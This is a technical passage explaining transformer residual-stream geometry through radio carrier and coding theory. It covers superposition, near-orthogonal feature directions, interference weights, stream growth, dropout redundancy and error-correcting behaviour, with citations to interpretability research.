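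A model may not use a signal in a particular task even if many of its components can read it. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. The model must have continued the text using other information about the language, which the replacement had left in place.

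## Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal carriers

In radio, a carrier is the agreed waveform a sender uses to transmit a message. When several senders share a medium, their carriers must differ enough for a receiver to separate one message from the sum. The residual stream is also a sum of many contributions, so we can ask what its carriers are and how well they keep signals apart.

### Sharing a medium by time, frequency or code

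A wireless medium has a limited number of independent dimensions, such as time slots and frequencies. *The Magic of Superposition* (2021), a survey of wireless systems, describes several ways of dividing them among senders. In time division, senders take turns. In frequency division, each has its own band. In code division, all transmit at once over the whole band, and each multiplies its message by its own code.

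Suppose three phones share four time slots. A's code is (1, 1, 1, 1), B's is (1, −1, 1, −1) and C's is (1, 1, −1, −1). A phone transmits its code to send a 1 and the negative of its code to send a 0. If A and C send 1 and B sends 0, the antenna receives the sum (1, 3, −1, 1). To recover A's bit, the receiver multiplies this sum by A's code slot by slot, adds up the results and divides by four, which gives (1 + 3 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1. The same calculation gives −1 with B's code and 1 with C's. This calculation projects the sum onto a code, and it recovers each bit because the codes are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero), so the other two signals cancel.

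Time division is the special case with codes such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). *Typical case behaviour of spin systems in random graph and composite ensembles* (2009) points out that no two senders' patterns overlap in this case. Frequency division uses waves of different frequencies, which are also orthogonal over a suitable interval. None of these schemes can perfectly separate more senders than there are dimensions.

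Code division still works beyond that limit, but less reliably. Four slots allow one more orthogonal code, (1, −1, −1, 1), and any fifth code must overlap with others. For example, the code (1, 1, 1, −1) has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of the four. If a fifth phone uses it to send a 1 while A, B and C transmit as before, the receiver reads 1.5 for A, −0.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 1.5 for the new phone. All the signs are still correct, but some combinations of bits from four other phones would flip the sign of the fifth phone's reading. *Quantum multiplexing with optical coherent states* (2009) describes this ability to add users beyond the limit of perfect operation as unique to code division.

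Token positions in a transformer are something like separate cables, because each has its own stream and only attention connects them. Layers provide a partial form of time division, since a signal written in layer 10 can't disturb a head in layer 3. But later components receive every earlier write that hasn't been cancelled. Within a single vector, the closest comparison is code division, with the vector's 768 numbers as the time slots and each write direction spread over all of them.

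### What would the carrier be?

The formula for code division is

$$c_\ell = a_\ell\,x_\ell,$$

where, in the notation of *Coded Many-User Multiple Access via Approximate Message Passing* (2024), $a_\ell$ is the fixed code of sender $\ell$ and the sign of the number $x_\ell$ gives the bit. The code identifies the sender and stays the same whatever the message is.

Another engineering scheme encodes the message in the choice of vectors. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) studies sparse superposition codes, in which the sender and receiver share a large dictionary of vectors and the sender transmits the sum of a few of them. If the dictionary is divided into ten sections of 1,024 vectors and the sender picks one from each, each choice conveys 10 bits, for a total of 100 bits.

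Both ideas appear in research on transformers. Wang describes each head or neuron as tuned to its own subspaces, which resembles code division because each subspace belongs to a component. The feature view is closer to a superposition code. For example, a direction that represents French text has that meaning whichever component wrote it, and the length of the vector along that direction gives the strength of the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) take this view in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

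In GPT-2 small, each inhibition head writes its signal along a line fixed by its weights, and the sign of its output indicates which of two names the mover head should avoid. This matches the formula for code division. But several inhibition heads send this signal to the same mover head, which responds to their sum, so the direction identifies what the message is about rather than which head sent it.

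Several heads can share a direction in this way without interfering if they write the same fact, because their signals reinforce each other. Two phones with nearly the same code, by contrast, would garble each other's bits because their messages are independent.

No study of transformer internals appears to make the comparison with code division explicitly. The closest work concerns vector symbolic architectures, which represent structured data by adding and multiplying long random vectors. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) recovered the items in such a sum using interference cancellation, a communications technique in which the receiver subtracts the signals it has already decoded. Combining this technique with sparse coding methods raised the best known information rate from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension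 for small sets of vectors and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones.

### Why exact orthogonality is impossible

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. These subspaces could be mutually orthogonal and fill the stream exactly (12 × 64 = 768), but that would leave no dimensions for the embeddings, the MLP layers or the heads in other layers. Mutually orthogonal subspaces for all 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions, twelve times as many as the stream has. Each of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons also has a write direction.

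One can calculate how much overlap this shortage forces on the heads. Let $P_i$ be the matrix that projects onto the write subspace of head $i$. The overlap of two heads is $\mathrm{tr}(P_iP_j)$, which equals the sum of squared cosines that Yamagiwa and colleagues call the projection kernel. Over all pairs, including each head with itself,

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{tr}(P_iP_j)=\Big\lVert\sum_i P_i\Big\rVert_F^2\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\mathrm{tr}\sum_i P_i\big)^2}{768}=\frac{9{,}216^2}{768}=110{,}592.$$

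The overlaps of heads with themselves account for 9,216 of this total. The rest averages at least 4.92 per ordered pair of different heads, of which there are 20,592. Random subspaces average 5.33, so no arrangement could reduce the average overlap by more than 8%.

One arrangement that reaches the minimum gives each layer 12 orthogonal subspaces and reuses the same 12 in every layer. Most pairs of heads then have no overlap at all, but each head shares its whole subspace with 11 others. Training can therefore do little about the total overlap between the heads' write subspaces, but it has a lot of freedom over which heads overlap. (The "avoidant" pairs on Wang's map, which compare write directions with read directions, also keep most of their chance overlap.)

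### Nearly orthogonal directions

The overlap between individual directions is usually small. In coordinates where one direction is (1, 0, …, 0), its cosine with any other unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to one, and for a random unit vector they all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$.

Now suppose that $k$ other features are active, each adding a unit vector in a random direction. A component that reads along the first direction picks up the sum of $k$ cosines, each with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Variances of independent terms add, so the typical size of the interference is

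$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

For a signal of size 1 in 768 dimensions, the interference is 0.26 with 50 active features and as large as the signal with 768.

The formula doesn't include the number of features the model can represent, because inactive features add nothing to the stream. This is why sparsity matters. Suppose a model represents 50,000 features, and a neuron activates for a feature when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 features active, that threshold is about two standard deviations above zero, and about 1,250 absent features would exceed it. With 10 active, the expected number is less than one.

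A separate question is how many directions fit if no two may have a cosine above some limit $\varepsilon$. Take $n$ random vectors whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance that a given pair exceeds the limit is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds it is below $n^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this number is no more than one, some choice of vectors must satisfy the limit. A suitable set therefore exists for any

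$$n\le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed in 768 dimensions | In 1,536 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.2 | about 2,200 | 4.7 million |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10¹⁵ |

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed number, which is the exponential growth often mentioned in writing on superposition. This growth is not always useful. In the first row, with a limit of 0.1, the formula guarantees only six directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. Better arrangements may fit many more directions than the formula guarantees, but the formula guarantees more than 768 only when the allowed cosine is several times the typical value of 0.036.

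*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends this description to features that need several dimensions. It models the stream as a sum of sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly orthogonal subspaces and proves upper and lower bounds on how many such subspaces fit in the stream.

A receiver can also do better than a single projection. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, it can recover all the features perfectly if the directions are random and few enough features are active. The standard algorithm compares the vector with its current reconstruction, projects the error back onto the feature directions, applies a threshold, and repeats. If the algorithm starts from zero, its first pass is one projection followed by a nonlinear function, which a layer of neurons can compute. Removing the remaining interference takes more passes, so the guarantee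 of perfect recovery doesn't apply to a component that reads the stream only once.

### How small networks arrange their features

For their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature. The network squeezes the features $x$ into a smaller vector $h$ and then tries to restore them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Some features count more than others in the loss. With 20 features and five dimensions, the network kept the five most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the others when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, it kept only the five most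 important features at any level of sparsity.

One dimension can store two features as an opposite pair, $h=x_1-x_2$, with $x_1$ read out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then $-h=-1$ and ReLU correctly returns zero for the second. If both are active with value 1, they cancel and the network recovers neither. When each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active in only one in 10,000 inputs on average, so sharing the dimension rarely causes errors.

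*Learning-Based Near-Orthogonal Superposition Code for MIMO Short Message Transmission* (2022) also obtains nearly orthogonal directions from training, using deep learning to produce a dictionary of them. Such a code has to work for every combination of entries, and there is no reason for some entries to occur together more often than others. In text, some words and ideas do occur together more often, which changes how their directions are best arranged.

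Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength. A network can represent both in one dimension by giving them the same vector of length $1/\sqrt2$. The reading for each feature is then the correct value of 1, with ½ coming from its own signal and ½ from the other's. The standard account calls the second half interference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using the same type of network and more realistic data. Each feature indicated whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that often appear together got similar directions, so "December" helped the network restore "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. If all twelve months appeared in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled out.

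This solution also needs smaller weights. To store $n$ features in the standard way, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about $n$. If the data vary along only $m$ dimensions, a network that exploits the correlations needs a total of only $m$. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, should therefore favour this solution, and experiments by Prieto and colleagues support this. Words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back with weight decay.

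In a smaller experiment, 12 features with circular correlations formed a circle in up to five dimensions, opposite pairs in six to ten, and orthogonal directions in twelve. So a network may either use interference or filter it out, depending on how many dimensions it has.

The earlier calculation for heads suggests why placement matters so much. For 50,000 unit directions in 768 dimensions, the same argument shows that the average squared cosine is at least 98% of its chance level. A network using that many directions can't avoid overlap, but it can put much of the overlap between features where it does little harm or even helps. These experiments restored lists of words and did not involve transformers, but they offer an explanation for the clusters of related features and the circle of months that other researchers have found in real language models.

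### GPT-2 as a vector symbolic architecture

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for nearly orthogonal carriers in GPT-2 small itself. Vector symbolic architectures rely on two operations:

- **Bundling** adds vectors. The sum $c_1+c_2$ resembles both $c_1$ and $c_2$ but is nearly orthogonal to an unrelated $c_3$, so one neuron can test whether either of two concepts is present.
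- **Binding** multiplies a vector by a matrix $M$. The sum $Mc_1+c_2$ no longer resembles $c_1$, but a reader that applies the inverse of $M$ can find it again.

In this account, a concept vector is the message, and a head's output matrix transforms it in a way that identifies its source to later layers. The account therefore allows both meanings of "carrier". Knittel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2's token embeddings and output matrices are nearly orthogonal, except for related tokens such as variants of "the".

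They then tried to rebuild the input weights of individual neurons as plain sums of token embeddings and, where needed, the output vectors of earlier components. In the first layer, more than 80% of neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.5 with such a sum. One neuron matched a list of first names, including "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", with a cosine of 0.69. In the middle layers, only 30 to 50% of neurons reached a cosine of 0.3.

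Even if all directions were random, the sum of the 20 best matches to any vector, chosen from 50,000, would have a cosine of about 0.5 with that vector. GPT-2's embeddings are not random, so the real chance level may be quite different, but the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing it. The consistent meaning of the lists is better evidence, although tokens with related meanings also have similar embeddings, so a list that starts with one name will tend to include others.

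The most convincing cases are neurons that need very few vectors. The input weights of one second-layer neuron had a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of just two first-layer neurons' output vectors, both with negative coefficients. When Knittel and colleagues switched off a neuron in a later layer that seemed to promote the word "to", the score of "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". These examples show that some neurons communicate through a few nearly orthogonal vectors, but not how much of GPT-2 works this way.

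### Carriers by design

Some networks use carriers in the engineer's sense because their designers put them there. *Superposition of many models into one* (2019) stores several models in one set of weights, each multiplied by its own random context vector. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, process several inputs at once. They multiply each input by its own random key, written $\odot$ below, and add the results:

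$$s=a^{(1)}\odot x^{(1)}+a^{(2)}\odot x^{(2)}.$$

If the keys have entries 1 and −1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, multiplying $s$ by $a^{(1)}$ again gives $x^{(1)}$ plus a scrambled $x^{(2)}$, which acts as noise. The network processes the sum as a whole, and separate keys then extract the result for each input. Each key depends only on its channel, not on the data, so it identifies the channel as a phone's code does.

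Keeping the channels separate requires changes to the network. Menet and colleagues widened the layers of image networks and trained them to preserve dot products approximately, so that nearly orthogonal signals stayed nearly orthogonal. Ordinary attention doesn't work with this scheme because it reduces each comparison of two positions to a single score, which mixes all the channels irreversibly. Menet and colleagues replaced it with a form of attention that doesn't calculate these scores individually. On a benchmark of long sequences, average accuracy fell by 1.07 percentage points with two inputs at once and by 3.43 points with four.

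MIMONets show that nearly orthogonal carriers can stay separable through many nonlinear layers if a network is built and trained for it. An ordinary language model learns its carrier directions in training instead of having them assigned, and the work on correlated features suggests that these directions may depend on what they represent.

### Do angles in the stream mean anything?

One objection is that angles in the stream may be as arbitrary as its coordinates. Rotating the stream changes no angles, but other changes of basis do. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers idealised networks in which any invertible change of basis, including a stretch, produces an equivalent network. A stretch can make the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular, so asking whether two write directions are orthogonal would be meaningless in such a network.

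Normalisation rules this out in real transformers. It divides each vector by its length (after subtracting the mean, in some models), which a rotation preserves but a stretch does not. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds evidence that the activations of separately trained copies of a transformer match after a rotation. Angles are therefore meaningful and, unlike coordinates, comparable between models.

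How much two signals interfere depends on the product of one signal's write direction and the other's read direction, so the angle between the two write directions doesn't determine it. This product stays the same under any change of basis. In Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's toy model, training tilted a head's read direction away from an unwanted signal that wasn't perpendicular to the wanted one. Near-orthogonality of the carriers matters most when too many signals are active for a read direction to avoid all the unwanted ones.

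### Privileged axes

Trained streams also depart from the theory, because a few coordinates take extreme values. Kurtosis, a common measure of this, indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 3 for a Gaussian and should be close to 3 for the coordinates of a vector with no special axes. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues measured values far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

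They also trained models with fixed random rotations built into every read and write, so that the stream and the components' calculations used different axes. These models performed as well as normal ones, and the kurtosis of the stream stayed near 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the components used, but they nearly vanished when each layer had its own rotation. The extreme values therefore seem to depend on many layers working in the same coordinates.

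Later experiments support their suspicion that Adam, the training algorithm, is responsible. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the kurtosis of a 12-million-parameter model rose more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed near it with gradient descent. Both versions reached the same loss, though Adam needed about a sixteenth as many steps. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. They then built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before using them, which removed the extreme values without making the model worse.

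Adam's dependence on coordinates also affects parts of a model outside the stream. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* reports an experiment with two transformers that started out identical except for a rotation inside each attention head, which did not change their predictions. After training with Adam, their QK matrices differed by 56%.

Adam is probably not the only influence on the extreme values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a lower learning rate also reduces them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites an analysis according to which extreme values and excessive attention to the first token occur together because normalisation is usually placed before each component.

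The freedom to rotate a finished model also helps with compression. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation to remove extreme values from large models, which makes it easier to store their numbers in four bits. The compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 kept 99% of its performance on tasks with no examples in the prompt.

The extreme values can still distort measurements of angles. Two vectors can have a cosine of about 0.5 when they share a single coordinate of 28 and their other 767 coordinates, of typical size 1, are unrelated. Rotation spreads the shared part over all the coordinates but doesn't change the cosine. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) avoid this problem in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* by subtracting the average vector before they compare representations. Kaul and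 colleagues observed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the text, so these coordinates resemble a radio carrier with little or no message.

In a LessWrong post about the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda compares the unembedding vector of the token a model predicts with the directions along which the stream varies most between prompts. The angle between them is about 84 to 87 degrees, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the whole model leaves it unchanged. The models have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions, and random directions in such spaces typically form an angle of about 89 degrees. The prediction is therefore somewhat more aligned with the main variation than chance would suggest, though Guda finds it striking that the two are so nearly perpendicular.

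The directions of greatest variation also affect the output. When Guda scrambled the stream along the most variable directions other than the prediction's own, the generated text changed at the first or second token on average. Scrambling 12 random dimensions instead changed the text visibly only after about 23 tokens.

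## Interference, noise and redundancy

In writing about the residual stream, "noise" refers to three different things. The first is what Shannon meant by it, random disturbance such as static on a telephone line. A trained transformer running normally has almost none, unless a researcher adds some to measure information in bits. The second is interference, the overlap between signals that share the stream. The third is interference weights, which are connections between features that serve no function and exist only because the features have to share dimensions.

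An engineer can reduce static by averaging several copies of a signal, because the static differs in each copy. Averaging doesn't reduce interference in a transformer, because running the model again on the same text reproduces the same interference. The model has to limit interference in other ways, such as by making a signal stronger or changing which directions overlap.

### Interference weights in a small transformer

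In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for useless connections in a transformer small enough to examine almost completely. The model, trained at Anthropic, has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so every linear path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

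Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input using only a few units at a time. The transcoder has 4,096 features in place of the layer's 1,024 neurons, and most features respond to something more specific than a neuron does. Adding back the transcoder's error makes the model's predictions the same as the original's.

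They then calculated a virtual weight for every direct connection:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to next-token scores | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions to next-token scores, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions to features, through four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions in the heads' QK circuits | 104.9 |

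The total is about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters, so training can't set them all independently. For example, the direct links from each token to each possible next token form a table of 16.8 million entries, all computed from the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Training that adjusts one entry will change many others.

Some of the results make no sense. For example, the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, a word from the capitalised title of an academic paper in the training text, because its paths make different errors. The direct path (including position) gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

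### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimate it from the KL divergence, a standard measure in nats of the difference between two probability distributions, here the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that affects only the score of token $j$, the estimate is

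$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$.

Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 30%. When their sources are active, the formula gives 0.0000045 nats for the larger weight and 0.105 for the smaller one. The smaller weight is over 20,000 times as effective because its target is a plausible next token. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which point to "T" and "E", because "utions" is an unlikely next token.

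Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight. If the weight affects only the score of token $j$, the change in loss at one position is

$$\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,[\,j\text{ is the actual next token}\,].$$

Since "utions" never follows "IN", the bracket is always zero for that weight. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so this one is slightly harmful and removing it can only reduce the loss.

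Most weights have so little effect that the model hardly needs them. The table shows what happened to the loss, normally 3.38 nats, when Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first:

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

The model got much worse when only 1% remained, which is roughly the number of parameters it started with.

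Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute, so it was estimated for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Nearly half of the sample was helpful on average, and for tens of percent the benefit was statistically significant. The full model must therefore have tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than its 2.9 million parameters. However, the most helpful 2.4% of all weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%.

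Counting helpful weights probably overestimates how much the model has learned, because the formula above treats any negative weight to a continuation that never occurs as helpful, however small its effect. Individual tokens may also be the wrong units. If words of one type tend to follow words of another, a single rule could replace thousands of links between tokens. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better units would reduce the number of weights more than filtering them better would.

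### Reading channels from raw weights

A large weight can be important or useless. One of the transcoder's features responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly raise the scores of Chinese characters. Another responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect to Arabic tokens. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, the weights at the very top of the effectiveness ranking are all helpful.

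Two large weights can also cancel. One feature is active almost only at newlines in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but the attention path carries nearly the opposite positional signal, so their sum hardly varies with position. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention provides evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature from responding at every space in the code.

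Maps based on weights alone, such as Wang's, have the same limitation. Two linked components may be active together, as Wang's most strongly linked neurons tend to be, but other paths may outweigh the effect of one on the other, or that effect may make predictions worse. A weak link may also matter, since the size of the weights from "IN" was only weakly related to how helpful they were. The one-layer model has no channels between successive heads, so nobody knows how many of these channels in larger models are interference.

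The idea of interference weights was easier to test in the 2022 toy network that compresses features and then restores them, because the right connections were known in advance. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) used this network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature should connect only to itself, but the virtual weights $W^{\top}W$ also connected it to others. When the researchers trained two copies from different random starts, the useful weights agreed between them, but the interference weights were unrelated.

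Olah and colleagues then gave a network a random pattern of connections to reproduce, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Useful weights and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. One definition of interference compares each weight with its ideal value, and another measures the weight's effect on the loss. Either could in principle be applied to a language model, but doing so for every weight of a large one would take too much computation. They called their results very preliminary.

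### Signals fade as the stream grows

How much interference damages a signal depends on the signal's strength relative to the rest of the stream. If every component wrote a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream would have length $\sqrt n$ after $n$ writes, and the hundredth write would be a tenth as long as the stream.

In many trained models, the stream grows faster than this. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, its length increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which multiplies it by nearly five. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer has to write a vector 30% as long as the stream if it writes at right angles to it, but only 4.5% as long if it writes in the same direction. One suggested reason for the growth is that outweighing an old signal with larger writes is easier than erasing it exactly.

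*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that normalisation makes the next layer depend much more on the stream's direction than on its size. So if a signal keeps its original size while the stream grows fivefold, later layers receive it at a fifth of its former strength. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically picks up 1/40 of the stream's length. A signal a tenth as long as the stream at layer 5 is four times as strong as that background. By layer 41, after the fivefold growth, it is weaker than the background unless other layers have renewed it or the components that read it use directions that avoid the rest of the stream.

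*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the stream also grows rapidly in a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, when it processes maths problems. But the vectors that its layers write grow more slowly than the stream. Relative to the stream, their length stays about the same through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. It is therefore hard for late layers, as well as early ones, to have much effect on the stream. Layers in the second half also tend to write in the direction the stream already has, so some old signals may grow with the stream rather than fade.

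The slow growth of the writes may come from the training method. At the start of training, normalisation makes all components write vectors of about the same length. Later components would need larger weights to match the stream's growth, which weight decay discourages. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also attributes weak late layers to the additive stream. Some designers have changed how writes are added. Kimi Team (2026) report in *Attention Residuals* that, with such a change, a model with 48 billion parameters had more uniform output sizes across its layers and did better on every task they tested.

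### Does dropout make networks add redundancy?

Engineers protect messages from noise with redundancy. A simple code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. This corrects any single error among the three copies but reduces the rate to a third. A network with spare dimensions could use them for this kind of protection or to store more features.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, studied this choice in networks trained with dropout, which sets a random fraction $D$ of the neurons to zero at each step of training. If a layer can carry an amount of information $C$ without dropout and the network uses no redundancy, each of $N$ layers loses a further fraction $D$, which leaves

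$$C(1-D)^N.$$

With a suitable redundant code, each layer can repair the damage before the next one adds more, as a repeater restores a telegraph signal. The network can then carry $C(1-D)$ through all its layers. At a dropout rate of $D = 10\%$, a 12-layer network keeps 90% of its capacity with redundancy and 28% without it.

Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, to a shortage of neurons. Redundancy offers a second explanation. If a network spreads each feature over several neurons to protect it, the features have to overlap even when there are as many neurons as features.

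Most of the evidence comes from image networks. Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to reproduce its input and found that information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. They also measured how quickly the variance of the neurons' activity falls from the most variable direction to the least. A redundant code uses only some of the possible patterns of activity, so its variance should fall steeply. More dropout generally made it fall faster, and in later layers the curve began to look like a step, as it would for an error-correcting code, though the step was not sharp and they did not identify a code. A steep fall can also come from the data, since the variance of natural images already falls steeply. In a large language model, the variance fell slowly, which by this measure means little redundancy.

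The formula with $N$ in the exponent fits a residual stream poorly because it assumes that every layer damages everything that passes through. In GPT-2, dropout mostly affects a component's output before it is added to the stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing parts of the signal, so the signal doesn't need repair at each step.

Training with dropout favors components that spread their signals across many coordinates. At 10% dropout, a signal in a single coordinate disappears one time in ten, while a signal spread evenly over 768 coordinates varies in strength by only about 1%, because dropout scales up the surviving coordinates to keep the average the same. An ordinary linear read gets this protection without any component having to detect or correct errors.

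### Tolerance of disturbances

Language models also tolerate disturbances to the stream that were absent from training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions in which small changes to a vector hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. The regions form during training and become more distinct with further training and in larger models.

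Tolerance to small disturbances in the residual stream is weak evidence of error correction. A random disturbance barely overlaps with any one component's read directions, so each component would pick up little of it even if nothing removed it. Any model that gives similar answers to similar texts must also tolerate small changes. Error correction requires later layers to reduce the disturbance while preserving the signal.

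In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a more specific prediction. A model that computes with features in superposition should suppress the small overlaps that interference produces, but respond when a single feature is clearly present. A disturbance split between two features should therefore have less effect than one concentrated on either of them. They rotated the stream's vector at an early layer towards one direction or a mixture of two, and measured how far it had to turn before the stream near the output changed by a set amount. They describe the response to a disturbance $v$ as a function of

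$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i^{\top}v|^p,$$

where $f_i$ are the feature directions and $w_i$ the model's sensitivity to each. If $p=2$, splitting a disturbance makes no difference once one allows for the two sensitivities. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has less effect. A model with $p=2$ also cannot single out more directions than the stream has dimensions, as superposition would require.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average $p$ | 95% interval |
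|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched texts, such as "he" and "she" | **2.42** | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched texts held up in five other models, but it is small. At $p=2.42$, an even mixture of two equally potent directions has to be only about 6% larger than a pure one to have the same effect. The directions may be imperfect copies of the model's real features, which would make $p$ look smaller than it is. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

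Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the tolerance they measured might be unrelated to error correction. In early attempts to find new features by looking for high values of $p$, they also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Do later layers restore damaged vectors?

A channel decoder compares what it receives with the signals the transmitter could have sent, and picks the closest. The later layers of a transformer would do something similar if they pulled unusual vectors towards those that real text produces. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in four models with about eight billion parameters each, by comparing vectors from real text with artificial ones that had the same averages and correlations.

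Real vectors generally became somewhat longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones became shorter at many layers. A vector can get shorter only if a layer writes partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions. After more layers, the artificial vectors grew at about the same rate as real ones. The layers also pushed pairs of real vectors apart but treated pairs of artificial ones as belonging to the same region. The earlier *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that artificial vectors lack the stable surroundings of real ones.

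These regions also help predict behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3.1 switch from English to Chinese by adding a vector to the stream, choosing its length so that the result fell in the middle of the region for Chinese. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed length.

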